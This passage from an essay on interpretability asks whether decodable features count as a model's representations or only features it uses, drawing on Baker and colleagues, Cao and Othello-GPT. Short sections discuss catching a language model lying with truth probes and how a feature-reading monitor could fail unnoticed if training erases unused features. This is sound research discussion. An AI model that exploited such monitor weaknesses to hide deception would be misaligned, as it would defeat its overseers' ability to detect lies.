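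A defender of reliance can therefore accept that the chess program has no representation of its queen policy and still use the policy to explain its games. If the policy results from how the program rates aggressive moves, an experimenter could test the explanation by lowering those ratings, which should make the program bring its queen out later. The test would change the evaluation routine, since there is no queen-policy feature to ablate. The objection is thus a reason not to infer that a model lacks knowledge because no feature encodes it, but it doesn't show that reliance is the wrong standard for the features that do exist.

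One observation in the 2024 essay even favors reliance. In small language models, some dictionary features worked as features for a noun's number when the model handled relative clauses, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested narrower meanings. The essay concludes that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which a list of the texts that activate it may not show.

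### Reading a model from the outside

Some people who study a model's activations don't need to know whether the model uses what they find. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a text was in the training data. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures decodable and used information separately at each layer. The decodable information score is how much better a linear probe predicts the correct next token than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. The used information score is based on how much information about the correct token the model's own final step exposes when applied to the layer's vector.

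The study then checks whether training raised either score more for texts in the training data than for other texts. If the decodable score rose by 0.6 bits for the training texts and by 0.1 bits for the others, an auditor could use the 0.5-bit difference as a trace of training, even if the used score showed no such difference. The used score is also a limited measure of reliance because it doesn't capture what the layers in between do with the information.

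Privacy provides another example. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines a speech model fine-tuned for transcription. Probes identified the speaker from the model's top layers better than a baseline did. The paper also reconstructs the activation vectors from known properties of the input, and finds that the speaker's identity contributes very little. That contribution measures how much of the vectors' variation a property accounts for, and doesn't show whether the model uses the property. But the successful probe is what matters for privacy, because anyone who publishes those vectors may reveal who was speaking.

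Baker and colleagues discuss such cases under the heading of external users. Recordings of a person's brain activity could serve as a signature that unlocks a device, regardless of what the activity did in the brain. The activity would then stand for the person's identity, and the device would be the external user.

These examples show that decodable features can be worth finding even if a model never uses them, but not that such features are the model's representations. An auditor or privacy officer needs evidence about the training data or the speaker, and "decodable" describes that evidence accurately.

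For some kinds of detection, however, decodability isn't enough. Many researchers hope to catch a model lying by comparing its statements with its internal states. Williams and colleagues point out that lying, as usually defined, means stating something one doesn't believe. Suppose a probe classifies a model's statement as false by reading a feature that the model never uses. The statement may well be false, but we can't conclude that the model lied, because a mistaken model could produce the same result.

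Williams and colleagues describe how researchers responded to doubts of this kind about early truth probes. A 2023 study used new datasets and moved activations along the directions its probes had found. This made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The result is evidence that the models use those directions, but it is still controversial whether models have beliefs or intentions in the sense that lying requires.

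A feature may also be easier for outsiders to exploit if the system already uses it. Brain–computer interfaces let an animal control a device through its brain activity. Baker and colleagues cite research on rhesus macaques suggesting that the activity patterns suitable for this may be largely limited to those already well established in the brain. They infer that it may matter whether the brain already uses a pattern. A monitor that reads a language model's features could face a similar problem. If the model doesn't use a feature, further training might change or erase it without making the model's answers any worse, so the monitor could fail without anyone noticing. Erasing a feature the model relies on would normally make its answers worse, although the model might come to rely on another copy.

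### One word for several projects

The remaining objection is that "representation" may not need a single standard. Baker and colleagues develop this view by separating four aspects of a state, using the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The state carries *information* if it depends statistically on something, such as the texture of the walls. The information is *useful* if it bears on the rat's goals. Wall texture is usually irrelevant to solving the maze, but it matters if the rat could climb out. The information is in a *usable format* if later processes could read it, and the rat *actually uses* the state if it affects what happens next.

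One of these aspects can be present without another. For example, the retina's output contains useful information in a format that isn't yet usable. Wall texture might be easy to read but useless for the task. Baker and colleagues use the four aspects to describe three levels at which researchers think about representation.

| Level | What counts as a representation | What it helps to explain | What it misses |
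|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any state that carries information about something | The mathematical properties of internal states, such as whether they separate different causes | Misrepresentation, imagined things, and which of several correlated things the state is about |
| 2. Usable | A state with useful information, a usable format or both | How a system could do a task, and what earlier processing achieves | Whether the system uses the state, and which task or decoder to assume |
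| 3. Used | A state that affects behavior or later processing | How the system actually does the task, and which state led to a particular error | States that will matter only after more learning, and often the exact format and content |

The fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, shows how the levels differ. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that this region responds to such outlets exactly as it does to faces. At Level 1 it makes no mistake, because its activity accurately indicates that something is either a face or an object that looks like one. At Level 2, a researcher who assumes that the region's task is to find people can say that it misrepresents the outlet as a face. At Level 3, the researcher needs evidence that the region affects what people perceive. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which stimulating it made people see something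 like a face, while damage to it impaired face recognition but spared other visual abilities.

Level 2 also explains why it is useful for a network to reformat information. Unlike Level 1, it allows later layers to represent more about the input than earlier ones.

Level 3 doesn't settle every question about content. Biologists have known for decades that certain cells help frogs catch prey, but they still disagree about whether the cells represent food or small moving objects. A successful intervention can't decide between two descriptions that predict the same effects. With language models, researchers can sometimes decide by building inputs for which the descriptions predict different outputs.

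Baker and colleagues conclude that the levels serve different research projects and that researchers should state which one they mean. At a 2024 conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, they asked visitors to their poster which level they used in their thinking and which in their publications. The answers varied, but nobody reported using a higher level in their publications than in their thinking. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers have a stronger notion of representation in mind than their published evidence supports.

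Rosa Cao, one of Baker's co-authors, had already distinguished at least four notions of representation in *What are representations for?* (2022): a person's own thoughts and experiences, patterns of activity that vary with something of interest, anything that plays the role of standing for something, and schemes that map contents to physical states. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, cite Cao's position as an example of pragmatism about both vehicles (the internal states that do the representing) and content (what those states represent).

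Cao's pragmatism ties representation to researchers' purposes but still requires something close to reliance. On this view, a state counts as a representation if researchers can reliably pick it out and can manipulate it to produce the effects expected from its supposed role. Whether a state meets the first condition depends on the probe used, and different projects may call for different roles. The second condition excludes patterns that a probe can find but that have none of the expected effects.

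Richmond, another of Baker's co-authors, thinks the philosophical task is to understand what the notion of representation enables scientists to do and explain, which need not involve finding a property that all representations share. The question for interpretability would then be whether calling a feature a representation helps explain the model's behavior. It could hardly help if the feature has no effect on that behavior, though the feature might still be important to someone studying how the model learns.

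If we allow several meanings, readers may confuse them. Brain Inspired's *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains* is a podcast episode about this problem. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery had surveyed people in the cognitive sciences and concluded that the field's use of "representation" was confused and unclear. They later argued that some variation may be acceptable and may even help disciplines communicate. According to the transcript from The Transmitter (2025), Cao thought that scientists should be free to use the word for things that have little to do with mental representations. Cao objected only to switching between the two senses and pretending to have an explanation. Machery thought that neuroscientists do keep the two senses separate.

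Research on language models gives some reason for concern because it uses "representation" in different senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* calls all decodable information "represented" and treats information that later computation uses as a separate category. Williams and colleagues reserve "representation" for components whose function is to drive behavior. Both usages are clear, but under the first, "the model represents truth" means that a probe succeeded, while under the second it means that the model has a state with a particular function. Landau and Keren consider it legitimate to move from the engineering sense to the philosophical one, provided that researchers then explain what representing consists in and what determines a representation's content.

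The objection therefore succeeds against reserving the word "representation" for features that a model relies on. But researchers who show only that a feature can be decoded still have no grounds for explaining the model's behavior as if they had shown that the model uses it.

Researchers who accept reliance as their standard may still divide a network into different features. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true division. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without treating only one of these as real, and the most useful division depends on what they want to explain. One laboratory might describe a language model with a few broad features to control its output, and another might use thousands of narrow ones to detect deception. Both descriptions could be correct if interventions support them.

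### One square on an Othello board

Editing Othello-GPT's direction for who owns the disc on a square changes the moves the model predicts. But Yetman, citing a 2023 study, reports that late in a game the model often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board. By then nearly every empty square is a legal move, so the model probably doesn't need the board state to predict one.

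This makes it possible to compare two cases with similar probe results. In the first, an early position, the direction predicts who owns the disc, and editing it changes the predicted moves. In the second, a late position, the direction predicts the owner equally well, but only at layers where the model's move is already determined. Suppose editing it there changes nothing.

Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions from different theories instead of choosing one theory to judge such cases. The conditions are that internal states carry information about the world, affect behavior, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share structure with what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five and therefore have robust internal representations, though they find the evidence on whether models have minds inconclusive. But their evidence for different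 conditions comes from different models and experiments, so it doesn't show that any single feature meets all five.

For example, part of their evidence for shared structure comes from a test in which GPT-3 had to name colors from numerical codes. According to Yetman, the right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time with the original codes, 36% when the researchers shifted all the codes but kept the relations between the colors, and 13% when they paired codes and names at random. This suggests that the model has learned how colors relate to one another, but the researchers inferred this from its answers and did not test any particular feature.

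In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) propose the stricter view that a state represents something only if the system itself can discover that the state is wrong. When a row of dominoes falls, the second tile indicates that the first has fallen and knocks over the third, but we gain nothing by saying it represents the first. Someone who takes white grains for salt expects them to taste salty, and drops the idea if they don't. By contrast, a network that judges age from photographs might label a young face with painted wrinkles "old". It has detected the wrinkles correctly but has no way to discover that the person is young.

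Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya conclude that feed-forward networks, in which information flows only from input to output, don't have representations. Their conclusion applies to Othello-GPT when it processes a list of moves. It is less clear whether it applies to a language model writing a long answer, since the model takes its own earlier words as input and sometimes corrects them.

Applied to the two Othello positions, the different views give these verdicts:

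| View | Early position, where the edit changes the moves | Late position, where the edit changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 in Baker and colleagues | Representation | Representation |
| Level 2 in Baker and colleagues | Representation | Representation |
| Level 3 in Baker and colleagues | Representation | Not a representation, unless other processing uses it |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* | "Represented" and used | "Represented" but not used |
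| Harding | Representation for choosing moves | Not a representation for choosing moves in such positions |
| Yetman | Representation | Plays no representational role here, though it does elsewhere |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Meets the information and causal conditions | Meets only the information condition |
| Williams and colleagues | Representation | Representation if guiding moves is still its function |
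| Cao | Representation, relative to the probe | Not a representation, unless another edit has the expected effect |
| Ramsey | Plausibly a representation, as part of a model of the board | Not a representation, because it isn't standing in for anything |
| Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya | Not a representation | Not a representation |

Most of these views agree about the early position. They disagree about the late one partly because some don't require use at all. Those that connect representation with use also differ over whether the use has to occur on the input in question. Williams and colleagues define a representation by its function, and a component can keep its function while idle, as a smoke alarm does when there is no fire. Harding's verdict depends on which positions the researcher includes in the task. If the task covers whole games, the early positions may be enough for the feature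 to pass, but if it covers only late positions like this one, the feature fails.
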